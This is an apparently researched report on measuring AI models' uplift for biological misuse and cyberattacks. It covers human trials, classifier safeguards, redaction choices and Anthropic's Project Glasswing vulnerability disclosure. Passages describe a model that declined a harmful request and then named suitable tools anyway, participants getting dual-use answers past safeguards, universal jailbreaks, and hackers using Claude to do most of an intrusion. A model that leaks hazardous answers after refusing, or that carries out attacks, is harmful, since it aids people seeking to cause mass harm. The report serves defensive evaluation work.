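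Christiano argues that precautions depend on what people believe a model can do. A company decides how well to guard a model against theft partly by estimating how much harm a thief could do with it, so a company that underestimates its model will guard it too little. Even a careful company can make this mistake, for example by wrongly assuming that its model cannot tell a test from real use. Governments also respond to demonstrated abilities, and without a serious accident, they depend heavily on test results. Christiano thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

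He weighs this against the harm of faster progress. Impressive results may attract investment, and researchers may learn from good tests what to improve, so that dangerous systems arrive sooner. He thinks this harm is real but fairly small. People who build models already have a good sense of their abilities, so publication mostly informs everyone else. The companies pushing hardest are already short of computing power and trained staff, so more enthusiasm will not speed them up much.

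He also expects investment now to use up easy improvements that somebody would otherwise make later. He guesses that speeding up AI by one day now through better agents (models set up to carry out multi-step tasks) slows it by about half a day later. He thinks a day gained once systems are very powerful is worth at least two days now, so on these figures the later delay makes up for the day lost now. Overall, he made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the downsides.

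Christiano pointed out that his opponents had mostly not put their case in writing. The objection he reports is that any acceleration leaves less time to make AI safe. Some people also expect the reverse of the half-day slowdown he predicts, because early investment may build momentum and attract more investment. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and his ratio depends partly on the answer. ARC Evals was more cautious. When it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude that summer, it left out the transcripts and the details of the agents it had built.

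Christiano's argument changes when the danger is misuse. In his scenario AI developers create the danger, and he could say that they learn little from publication that they do not already know. A would-be attacker is an outsider, and may learn as much from a published score as a government does. On the other hand, the main drawback he was weighing was faster AI research, and a virology score does little to speed that up. His point about precautions still applies, and xAI's response is an example. Götting and colleagues' choice to publish the general finding and hold back the details fits these considerations fairly well, and resembles the advisory board's first proposal for the bird flu papers.

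### What companies and governments leave out

SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 contains a good example of a redaction that removes almost nothing the reader needs. In one test the model declined to recommend a design tool for a harmful purpose, then named suitable tools anyway. SecureBio quoted the reply but replaced the purpose and the tools with descriptions in square brackets, such as "[several examples of correct answers]". The redacted quote still shows readers that a refusal can give away the answer.

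Other redactions are harder to assess. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]". In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic said that the internal version held information that could help "threat actors", proprietary information and unfinished analyses. When a company removes all of these from the same document, an outsider cannot tell whether a particular redaction protects the public or the business.

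Caution can also weaken the measurement. Reflection AI ran a small trial in which people with little scientific training wrote laboratory plans with a model's help. Outside experts wrote the marking scheme and deliberately left out several key items so that it could not serve as a guide. A plan could therefore meet every item in the scheme and still lack something essential.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, spent its first two years sharing results mainly within government and with AI companies. In December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combines tests of more than 30 models but withholds the details of high-risk tasks and avoids comparing particular models or developers. The public still gets the warning, and an attacker gets less help in choosing a model, but outsiders can't see which company has the most to fix.

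Published detail lets outsiders check a company's judgement. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, independent reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the model probably fell short of the company's threshold for helping to develop new chemical or biological weapons. They also warned that the same depth of testing would not be enough for more powerful models.

### Knowing the answer and doing the work

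A high score shows that the model can often pick out the right explanation when somebody describes a laboratory problem accurately. It doesn't show that the person will succeed, because in the test an expert has already described the problem and narrowed the possible answers to a short list. A beginner has to notice that something is wrong, decide which details matter, judge the reply and then carry out the work by hand.

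Hendrycks and Hiscott drew a much stronger conclusion. They reasoned that only a few hundred people have trained in the top virology programmes, whereas hundreds of millions use AI models, so the chance of a deliberate release grows "by orders of magnitude". This assumes that a model's advice gives its users something close to a virologist's skill. The test cannot support that assumption, because it compares a model with experts and does not measure how much the model improves what its users can do.

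Some of Anthropic's own evidence suggests the opposite. Science fellows whom the company asked to try designing a dangerous agent with Mythos 5.1 found that they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions. Across these exercises, users who did not know how to challenge the model tended to carry its mistakes forward. But designing something new is harder than repairing a known procedure, so beginners might do better with the problems in the VCT.

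Anthropic calls its automated biology tests "necessary but not sufficient" for judging risk. Low scores on such a test are more informative than high ones, because a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory. But Anthropic treats any VCT score at or above the expert average as notable, and every model in the table is far above it, so the test can no longer rule out concern about a new model. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's shift from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it meaningfully expands people's ability to cause harm. Answering the second question requires trials in which people do the work.

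## Two trials of beginners using language models for biology

Early uplift trials tested planning on paper, comparing people who used a language model with people who used only ordinary tools. In 2024 the research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with a language model and those they wrote with the internet alone. OpenAI ran a similar test that year on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 improved their answers slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

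Two longer studies of beginners, both published in February 2026, had results that at first seem to conflict. In one, people worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, and those with language models were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks than those without. In the other, people answered biology questions on a computer, and those with models were several times as accurate. Both studies used models from around mid-2025, which are now well behind the best.

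### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The nonprofit Active Site ran the laboratory trial with 153 participants in Cambridge, Massachusetts (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most participants were undergraduates. None had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques, but about half studied a biological subject.

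All 153 participants took a four-hour course in using language models. A random draw then assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus language models. Both groups could search the web, watch videos and read discussion forums, but not ask anyone for help. Software blocked AI tools on the first group's laptops. The second group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally filter out hazardous requests, so those filters cannot explain a weak result.

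The participants then had 39 sessions of four hours each to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used harmless materials that could not combine into anything dangerous. Staff told participants what to achieve but left them to find a method, work out what the equipment did and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

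Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the success rates for each task. The second, third and fourth tasks form the core sequence.

| Task | Internet alone | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping cells alive and growing | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA | 18% | 16% |
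| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring an amount of genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Before the trial began, the researchers registered the last row as their main measure. Five of the 76 people with the internet alone completed the core sequence, as did four of the 77 people with models. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a risk ratio of 0.79, the same quantity as the uplift ratio U. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

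### What nine completions can show

That interval includes ratios of one half, 1 and 2, so the models could have halved a beginner's chances, made no difference, or doubled them. It is so wide because only nine people in the trial finished. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. If one more person with a model had succeeded and one fewer without one, the ratio would have been 1.23.

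The trial could have missed a real doubling of the success rate. If 4% of all such beginners would succeed with the internet alone and 8% with models, a trial of this size should produce about three completions in the first group and six in the second. But by chance, the first group would have five or more about 19% of the time, and the second would have four or fewer about 25% of the time. Both would happen in about one trial in twenty. The result is more consistent with models having no effect, since a true rate of 6% in both groups would give between four and five completions in each, almost exactly what happened. So the result is some evidence against a doubling, but too little to rule it out.

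The researchers planned for the trial to have 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, which required about 75 people in each group. They recruited enough people, but the tasks were much harder than experts and pilot tests had suggested. Given the 6.6% success rate in the internet group, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so doubling them would raise the success rate to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%.

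A larger trial would help, but by a standard formula it would need about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as took part, to have a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. Easier tasks would also produce more completions, but they would be less realistic.

For this reason Vaccaro and colleagues object to reading "no significant difference" as a finding of safety, and recommend an equivalence test. Researchers decide beforehand how large an effect must be to concern them, and claim safety only if the data rule out effects of that size or larger. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of such a limit. By that standard the laboratory trial is fairly reassuring, because the upper end of its interval is 2.62. But Hong and colleagues did not set a limit in advance, and a fivefold limit is lenient. Whether a doubling would matter depends on how many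 people would try and how much damage one success could do, which the trial did not measure.

*BioTIER* (2026), a paper introducing a test of how well models refuse hazardous biology requests, similarly attributes part of the trial's inconclusive result to the many failures in both groups.

### Signs of help along the way

Enough people succeeded at the cells task to allow a more informative comparison. Among everyone in the trial, 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would appear about 6% of the time (P = 0.059), slightly above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the gap was statistically significant (P = 0.025). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner.

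The second comparison is weaker evidence than the first, even though its P value is lower. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but people decide later whether to keep attending, and access to a model could influence that decision. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. With four independent tests and no real effects, there is about a 19% chance that at least one result will be significant at the 5% level. A modest benefit on this task is still the most likely explanation, because the gap appears in both comparisons and the group with models was also faster.

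Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that language models multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 for a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 for the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35).

These estimates use more of the data than the main result, which ignores participants who completed only one or two core tasks. But they deserve less weight, because the researchers planned the analysis after seeing that completions were rare. There are many reasonable ways to combine five tasks, and researchers who choose one after seeing the results may favour a pattern that arose by chance. Hong and colleagues tried several versions, which gave broadly similar answers, and labelled the analysis as post hoc. This reduced the risk but could not remove it. Combining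 the tasks also assumes that help with one task is evidence about help with the others, and most of the successes came from the two easiest. Even if the estimates are taken at face value, the interval is consistent with no effect.

They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group than of the other group completed every step except the final step of assembling the DNA. These results are not independent, because someone who starts a task counts at the first step and probably at the second and third too. A group that starts more often will therefore lead at most of the later steps. The pattern mainly suggests that models helped people begin and get further before they failed.

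### Where the model group got stuck

This progress may not have led to more completions because few of the people in the model group who produced the virus also assembled the DNA. Active Site's percentages imply that about 14 people in the model group produced the virus, compared with nine in the internet group. Participants had to succeed with the cells before they could attempt the virus, so all 23 had done two of the three core tasks. Five of the nine without models also assembled the DNA, but only four of the 14 with models did. If half of the other ten had managed it, the main result would have been nine completions in the model group and five in the internet group.

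That comparison was also made after the fact, and the numbers are small. But a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), points to the same task. It drew on the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose suitable materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group were counted as having requested the right materials. Many of them had also requested wrong ones, and then used those. By the new count, only 29 people reached the hands-on stage with a plan that could have worked.

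Twelve people in the group completed the task. That is 21% of all 56, which makes the manual work look like the main obstacle, but 41% of the 29 who chose correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper limit, since people who chose wrongly might have failed in the lab anyway. They conclude that the models' mistakes explain part of the disappointing result. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that models often proposed incorrect materials for this task.

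The recount covers only the model group, so it can't show whether people without models made fewer such mistakes. It does change what to expect from newer models, because a better chatbot will give better advice even though it won't improve a user's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes found in the recount, and that the older models handled badly worded questions much worse, which beginners are likely to ask.

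### Eight sets of questions on a computer

The other study came from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. ("In silico" means on a computer.) Some tasks were multiple-choice questions, and others required programming or a long series of written answers. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

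Ten people from mostly non-technical backgrounds, such as English, film and psychology, answered the questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, so the researchers could compare each person's results in the two conditions. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer tasks. Most of them did a single task, either with models or without. Participants with models could switch between several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

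Overall, beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. On a test of practical work with human pathogens, beginners scored 10.4% with the internet alone and 41.3% with models, while experts scored 31.0%. Beginners with models beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The exception was a molecular biology test, on which experts scored 32.5% and beginners with models scored 25.3%.

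Models helped on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, a long virology design task, people without models scored 58.2% and people with them 53.4%, which the researchers regard as no real difference. They attribute this to a published paper they had given every participant, which explained the central technique. Participants did not have to search for the method, so a model had little to add. This suggests that a model's value depends on how good people's other sources are. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so this set is poor evidence either way.

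### Reading "4.16 times"

The figure of 4.16 overstates the rise in accuracy. After adjustment, models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times, which is still a large effect. The 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio. Zhang and colleagues give its interval as one for an odds ratio, and their accuracy figures are consistent with that. Odds at 5% are 5 to 95, or 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%.

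Several of the sets, including the virology test, also used all-or-nothing marking, which magnifies differences. If a question has six independent statements, an increase in accuracy on single statements from about 61% to about 81% raises the score from 5.1% to 27.7%. The researchers also measured how far each answer was from the correct one, which gives credit for partial success. The people with models did better on that measure too.

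The comparison with experts somewhat favors the beginners, who had up to an hour and a half on most of the multiple-choice sets. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models.

The study also had only ten participants, and asking them hundreds of questions doesn't make up for that. Participants knew whether they had a model, so those with one may have tried harder or expected to do better. A few participants found questions from two of the task sets online. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one set and asked people not to look at the answers to the other. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the study, though few participants used it. These problems could not easily explain the whole gap, which is large and appears in many task sets, but they make the exact multiple uncertain.

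The study also tested models alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. On most question sets with model-only results, the best model outscored people using models. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while beginners with models scored 25.3%. Vaccaro and colleagues define a synergy ratio, which divides the score of people with AI by the higher of the scores that people and AI get alone. The ratio for the molecular biology test is about 0.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, people with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%, a ratio of about 1.3.

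According to the study's abstract, 89.6% of participants with models reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The main text has a weaker version, that these participants didn't indicate any difficulty in their written comments. Some may have met refusals without mentioning them, or asked only questions that safeguards were never meant to stop, since much dual-use biology is ordinary science. The figure is good evidence that safeguards in mid-2025 rarely hindered these tasks, but it doesn't show how they would have handled an openly malicious request.

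Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but false answers might deter misuse better than refusals, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. But a model cannot reliably distinguish a student from an attacker, so it would also give false answers to some honest users. This could endanger people working in laboratories, who rely on accurate advice to stay safe.

### Why the results differ

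Part of the gap comes from how well people could do with only the internet. The virology test was designed to use questions that a web search would not answer, so people without a model were bound to do badly. In the laboratory trial, the internet-only group had eight weeks, unlimited attempts and many instructional videos. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. A model that helps a lot when web searches fail may therefore add little when people have good videos and weeks to practise.

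The two studies also counted different things as success. A participant working on a computer can succeed by copying a model's correct answer, but one working in a laboratory must also keep the cells free of contamination and notice when they look unhealthy. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That is a reasonable reading of two studies, although they also differed in their participants, tasks and time limits.

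People often attribute the difference to tacit knowledge, know-how that comes from experience and is hard to write down or teach. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes several kinds. "Weak" tacit knowledge, such as an expert's hunch about why an experiment failed, could be put into words but rarely is. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory needed for careful sterile work. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a team whose members have learned to work together. A chatbot can supply much of the weak kind, which is largely what the Virology Capabilities Test measures. A chatbot can also describe a manual skill, but the user still has to practise it.

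Jia and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, think that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on this barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, whereas learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. As evidence that ordinary people can learn the basics, they cite the roughly 131,500 biology and biomedicine degrees that US institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international biological engineering competition each year.

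Those students had teachers, unlike the people in the trial. Still, the trial supports part of the argument, because more than half of the internet group kept their cells alive and growing, a task that Hong and colleagues say people had expected to be difficult because it usually requires a mentor. The low completion rate for the whole sequence supports the other side, though the reanalysis shows that poor planning caused some of the failures. Tacit knowledge seems to vary in how hard it is to acquire, since people can learn some of it in a few weeks and models may soon be able to explain some of it.

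How well people use a model also matters. In the laboratory trial, participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but use varied greatly, and 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. By the end, participants with models thought them less helpful than they had in the second week, while those without models had become more convinced that models would have helped.

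Heavier users of the models were not noticeably more successful with the cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that more use does not simply produce better results. The evidence is weak because people who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide a benefit. The researchers leave two explanations open. Tests such as the virology one may exaggerate what models do for untrained people, and their own trial may underestimate what people with more practice could achieve.

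The people in Zhang and colleagues' study were probably better at using models. Some had worked on evaluating language models or writing prompts, and most of those who answered the written questions were paid staff. Even so, they scored well below the models alone. Both groups were also overconfident, averaging about 45% with models and 35% without on answers they said they were completely sure of. A beginner who can't tell a good answer from a bad one has trouble knowing when to follow the model, and in a laboratory each wrong choice wastes days. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests for this reason that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners. Neither study tested that properly. In the laboratory, prior experience didn't detectably change the effect of having a model on the cells task, but all the participants there had very little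 experience.

### What forecasters had expected

Before Active Site released its results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a panel of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

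| | Internet alone | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, although with only 17 of them the difference could be partly chance. Their error about the internet group is more interesting, because someone who thinks three in ten beginners can already do the work will see much more existing danger than someone who thinks one in fifteen can, regardless of what AI adds.

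The panel also estimated the chance that human activity, accidental or deliberate, would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The panel was right to change its estimate only a little, since the trial had not ruled out a doubling. When Parry and colleagues asked the panel to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, the median estimate rose to 0.7%. The panel therefore expected even a fivefold uplift to only about double the risk, presumably because laboratory skill is one of several things an attacker needs.

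### What the researchers published

Both teams had to consider whether their results were hazardous. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their paper creates an attention hazard, because people with little training could learn from it that models can bring them up to expert level on some tasks. They left out operational details but published the overall scores, arguing that concealing the finding would hold back the design of safeguards. The virology test's organisers had made much the same choice.

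Active Site's decision to publish was easier because the tasks were harmless and the main result would discourage an attacker. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks and authorised publication. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the board. Hong and colleagues state that they consulted funders on parts of the design but that the funders had no authority over it. They registered their main measure in advance and released their analysis code, which makes it harder for anybody to slant the results.

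### Trials of newer models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of comparable size with 2026 models. Apart from AI companies' own small trials, such as Anthropic's, the evidence about newer models comes mostly from tests without human participants. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its study.

The small planning trial that Reflection AI reported in November 2026 used newer models but had no group with the internet alone. Participants had five hours to write a plan using only an early version of the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, a model from another company. The results can therefore suggest how much more Beam helps than an existing model, but not how much more either model helps than a web search. Reflection AI notes that the result was not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

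Trials lag behind new models because they are slow. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, according to Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). Preparing and conducting the trial took four people more than a year. The cost, $1.9 million, was a smaller obstacle than finding staff who could run it. Righetti would like a trial every six months, with cheaper automated tests for the models released in between. *BioTIER* likewise describes uplift studies as too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace tests of the models themselves.

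Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to estimate how uplift rises with scores on standard tests. Researchers would then predict each new model's uplift from its scores and run a new trial when the prediction looks worrying. So far there are too few trials to fit such a formula. The laboratory trial is also a reason not to rely on one too early, because several of the models in it were already scoring far above specialists in virology.

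The panel of forecasters expected little change. Their median prediction was that 7% of the model group would complete the core sequence if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues' findings are a reason to expect more, because errors that newer models no longer make had stopped many people at the DNA task, the only one where the model group did worse than the internet group. With better advice, people would still have to do the manual work, and even those with a workable plan usually failed at it.

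Righetti argues that releasing a model before the next trial is tolerable only if misuse in the meantime is unlikely and the company can tighten the safeguards later, which rules out open-weight models. Righetti also wants companies to develop reliable safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because building them takes months.

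## Restricting answers and restricting access: Claude from Opus 4 to Mythos

Anthropic has used two methods to keep dangerous abilities from people who might misuse them. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 to the public but added filters that block help with weapons. In April 2026 it kept a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and let selected organisations use it to find and fix software flaws. Since June 2026 it has combined the two methods by offering one model under two names, with tighter safeguards for the public than for vetted users.

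### Opus 4 and the trial behind its safeguards

The filters are part of Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard. The company's policy requires this standard for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and for any model that the company cannot yet show falls well short of that. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 could give such help, but it applied the standard anyway, partly to refine the protections before it needed them, much as Righetti recommends.

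One reason for doubt was a small uplift trial that Anthropic described in the model's safety report. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans.

| Group | Average score | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 25% | |
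| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

In its threat analysis, Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was sensible with groups this small. If the internet group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have given a ratio of 3.15.

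The upper limit was much less useful. Because the internet group scored 25%, even perfect plans from the other group would have produced a ratio of only 4, too low to reach the limit. Anthropic's alternative limit was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was also impossible to reach, because the difference could be at most 0.75. The trial's results could have reassured Anthropic or left it uncertain, but the ratio could not have shown that a model was clearly dangerous.

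The participants also only wrote plans, and every participant made critical errors. Anthropic regards such trials as much weaker evidence than real attempts, and says it kept a similar limit for them out of caution. Its other tests of Opus 4 gave mixed results. The model scored 0.83 on one long virology task, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign that ASL-3 was necessary. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Sonnet 4, the weaker model, remained under the older standard.

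Anthropic measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023. Because that baseline is fixed, small increases from one release to the next still show up in the total.

OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The company treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level in its safety policy for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

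### How a classifier withholds an answer

The main new filter on Opus 4 was a set of classifiers. These are separate AI systems that read what the user sends and what the model writes, and step in when they detect harmful content. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. They target a narrow class of answers, mainly extended help with the many steps of making a weapon. They are not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula of a well-known chemical weapon, because withholding those would hardly slow anyone down.

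People find jailbreaks, which are ways around such filters. The most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, makes a model answer a whole range of questions as if it had no safeguards. Anthropic expected people to find new ones, so it offered rewards to outsiders who reported them and planned to retrain the classifiers on similar examples.

A thief who copied the model's weights could run it without any classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the standard therefore covers theft as well as misuse. One of the more than 100 security controls limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are so large, copying them out under this limit would give the company time to notice.

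A classifier cannot detect why someone is making a request. Growing a dangerous virus may be a step towards a weapon or a vaccine, and one common blood-pressure drug came from a toxic component of snake venom. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and widening it stops more attackers but also obstructs more scientists.

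### What biologists lost

The margin was widest when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 was the first publicly available model in the Mythos class, Anthropic's strongest, and at launch the company blocked almost all biology questions. When a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That is an average over all users, most of whom seldom ask about biology or hacking. A virologist would have triggered the filter in nearly every working session.

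In August Anthropic rewrote the rules that define harmful and harmless biology, retrained the classifier and cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The change mostly helped doctors and people with questions about symptoms, test results or coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Anthropic conceded in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

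These figures count interruptions, so they are a poor measure of lost research. A scientist loses a little quality or time if the weaker model can do the job, but may have to give up on the task if it can't. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months while it improved the filter. So biologists bore much of the burden of an early release that mostly benefited other people.

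As a remedy, Anthropic developed the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. The program gives approved researchers a version of the model with safeguards designed for professional work. The first participants had joined by September 2026, but Anthropic initially offered that version only to organisations in the United States.

### A model that does the work

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The hackers broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few points in each operation. The estimate comes from the company alone, as does much of the public evidence on how attackers use AI.

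A company that refuses such a customer is withholding labour and skill as well as information. A person who directs an AI agent against a network may never learn which flaw the agent used, whereas the reader of a hazardous paper has to understand it and then act on it. In the laboratory trial of beginners, participants still had to do the manual work, but in software the model can carry out most of the steps itself. Fable 5's classifiers therefore cover the stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving through it, as well as explanations of how to attack.

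A company also has more control over a service than a journal has over a printed paper. It can watch how customers use a model, change what the model will do, and close an account. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days so it could detect attacks spread over many requests. Business customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data lost some privacy. After they complained, Anthropic announced a system that would store the data on the customer's infrastructure.

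### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human direction.

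One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem. The developers repaired both flaws before Anthropic described them.

Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted to stop people using these skills for attacks, and believed no other company did either. It also expected other companies to build similar models soon. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic gave the model to 11 large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in model credits and gave $4 million to open-source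 security organisations.

The plan suits software for the reasons Shevlane and Dafoe gave, and the organisations that maintain widely used programs can protect millions of other people. But in biology, no small group of defenders could have used a few months' lead to fix everyone's vulnerability to a virus.

Within about six weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws while testing the model on one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000, 400 of them serious.

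### Reporting flaws without revealing them

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and which often depend on volunteers. It follows coordinated disclosure for the flaws found in these projects. Usually, one of six outside security firms first reproduces the flaw to confirm that it is real, and judges its severity. After someone checks that no fix already exists, the project's maintainers receive a private report. Some maintainers ask for the unchecked findings instead, and receive them directly.

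Under the policy in force during 2026, Anthropic generally publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The deadline pressures maintainers to act, and the delay after a patch gives users time to install it.

In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can feasibly work out the flaw from the hash. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. This lets a company prove that it had certain information on a given date without revealing it. The hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real or serious, so outsiders have to trust the company about that until the details are published.

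### Repairs did not keep pace

By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. In its first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number. Most of the flaws had been reported less than 90 days earlier, and maintainers sometimes patch flaws without announcing it. Anthropic also admitted that it was adding to the workload of already overworked maintainers.

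Five months later the backlog was much larger. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed these totals for flaws of every severity as of 2 November.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
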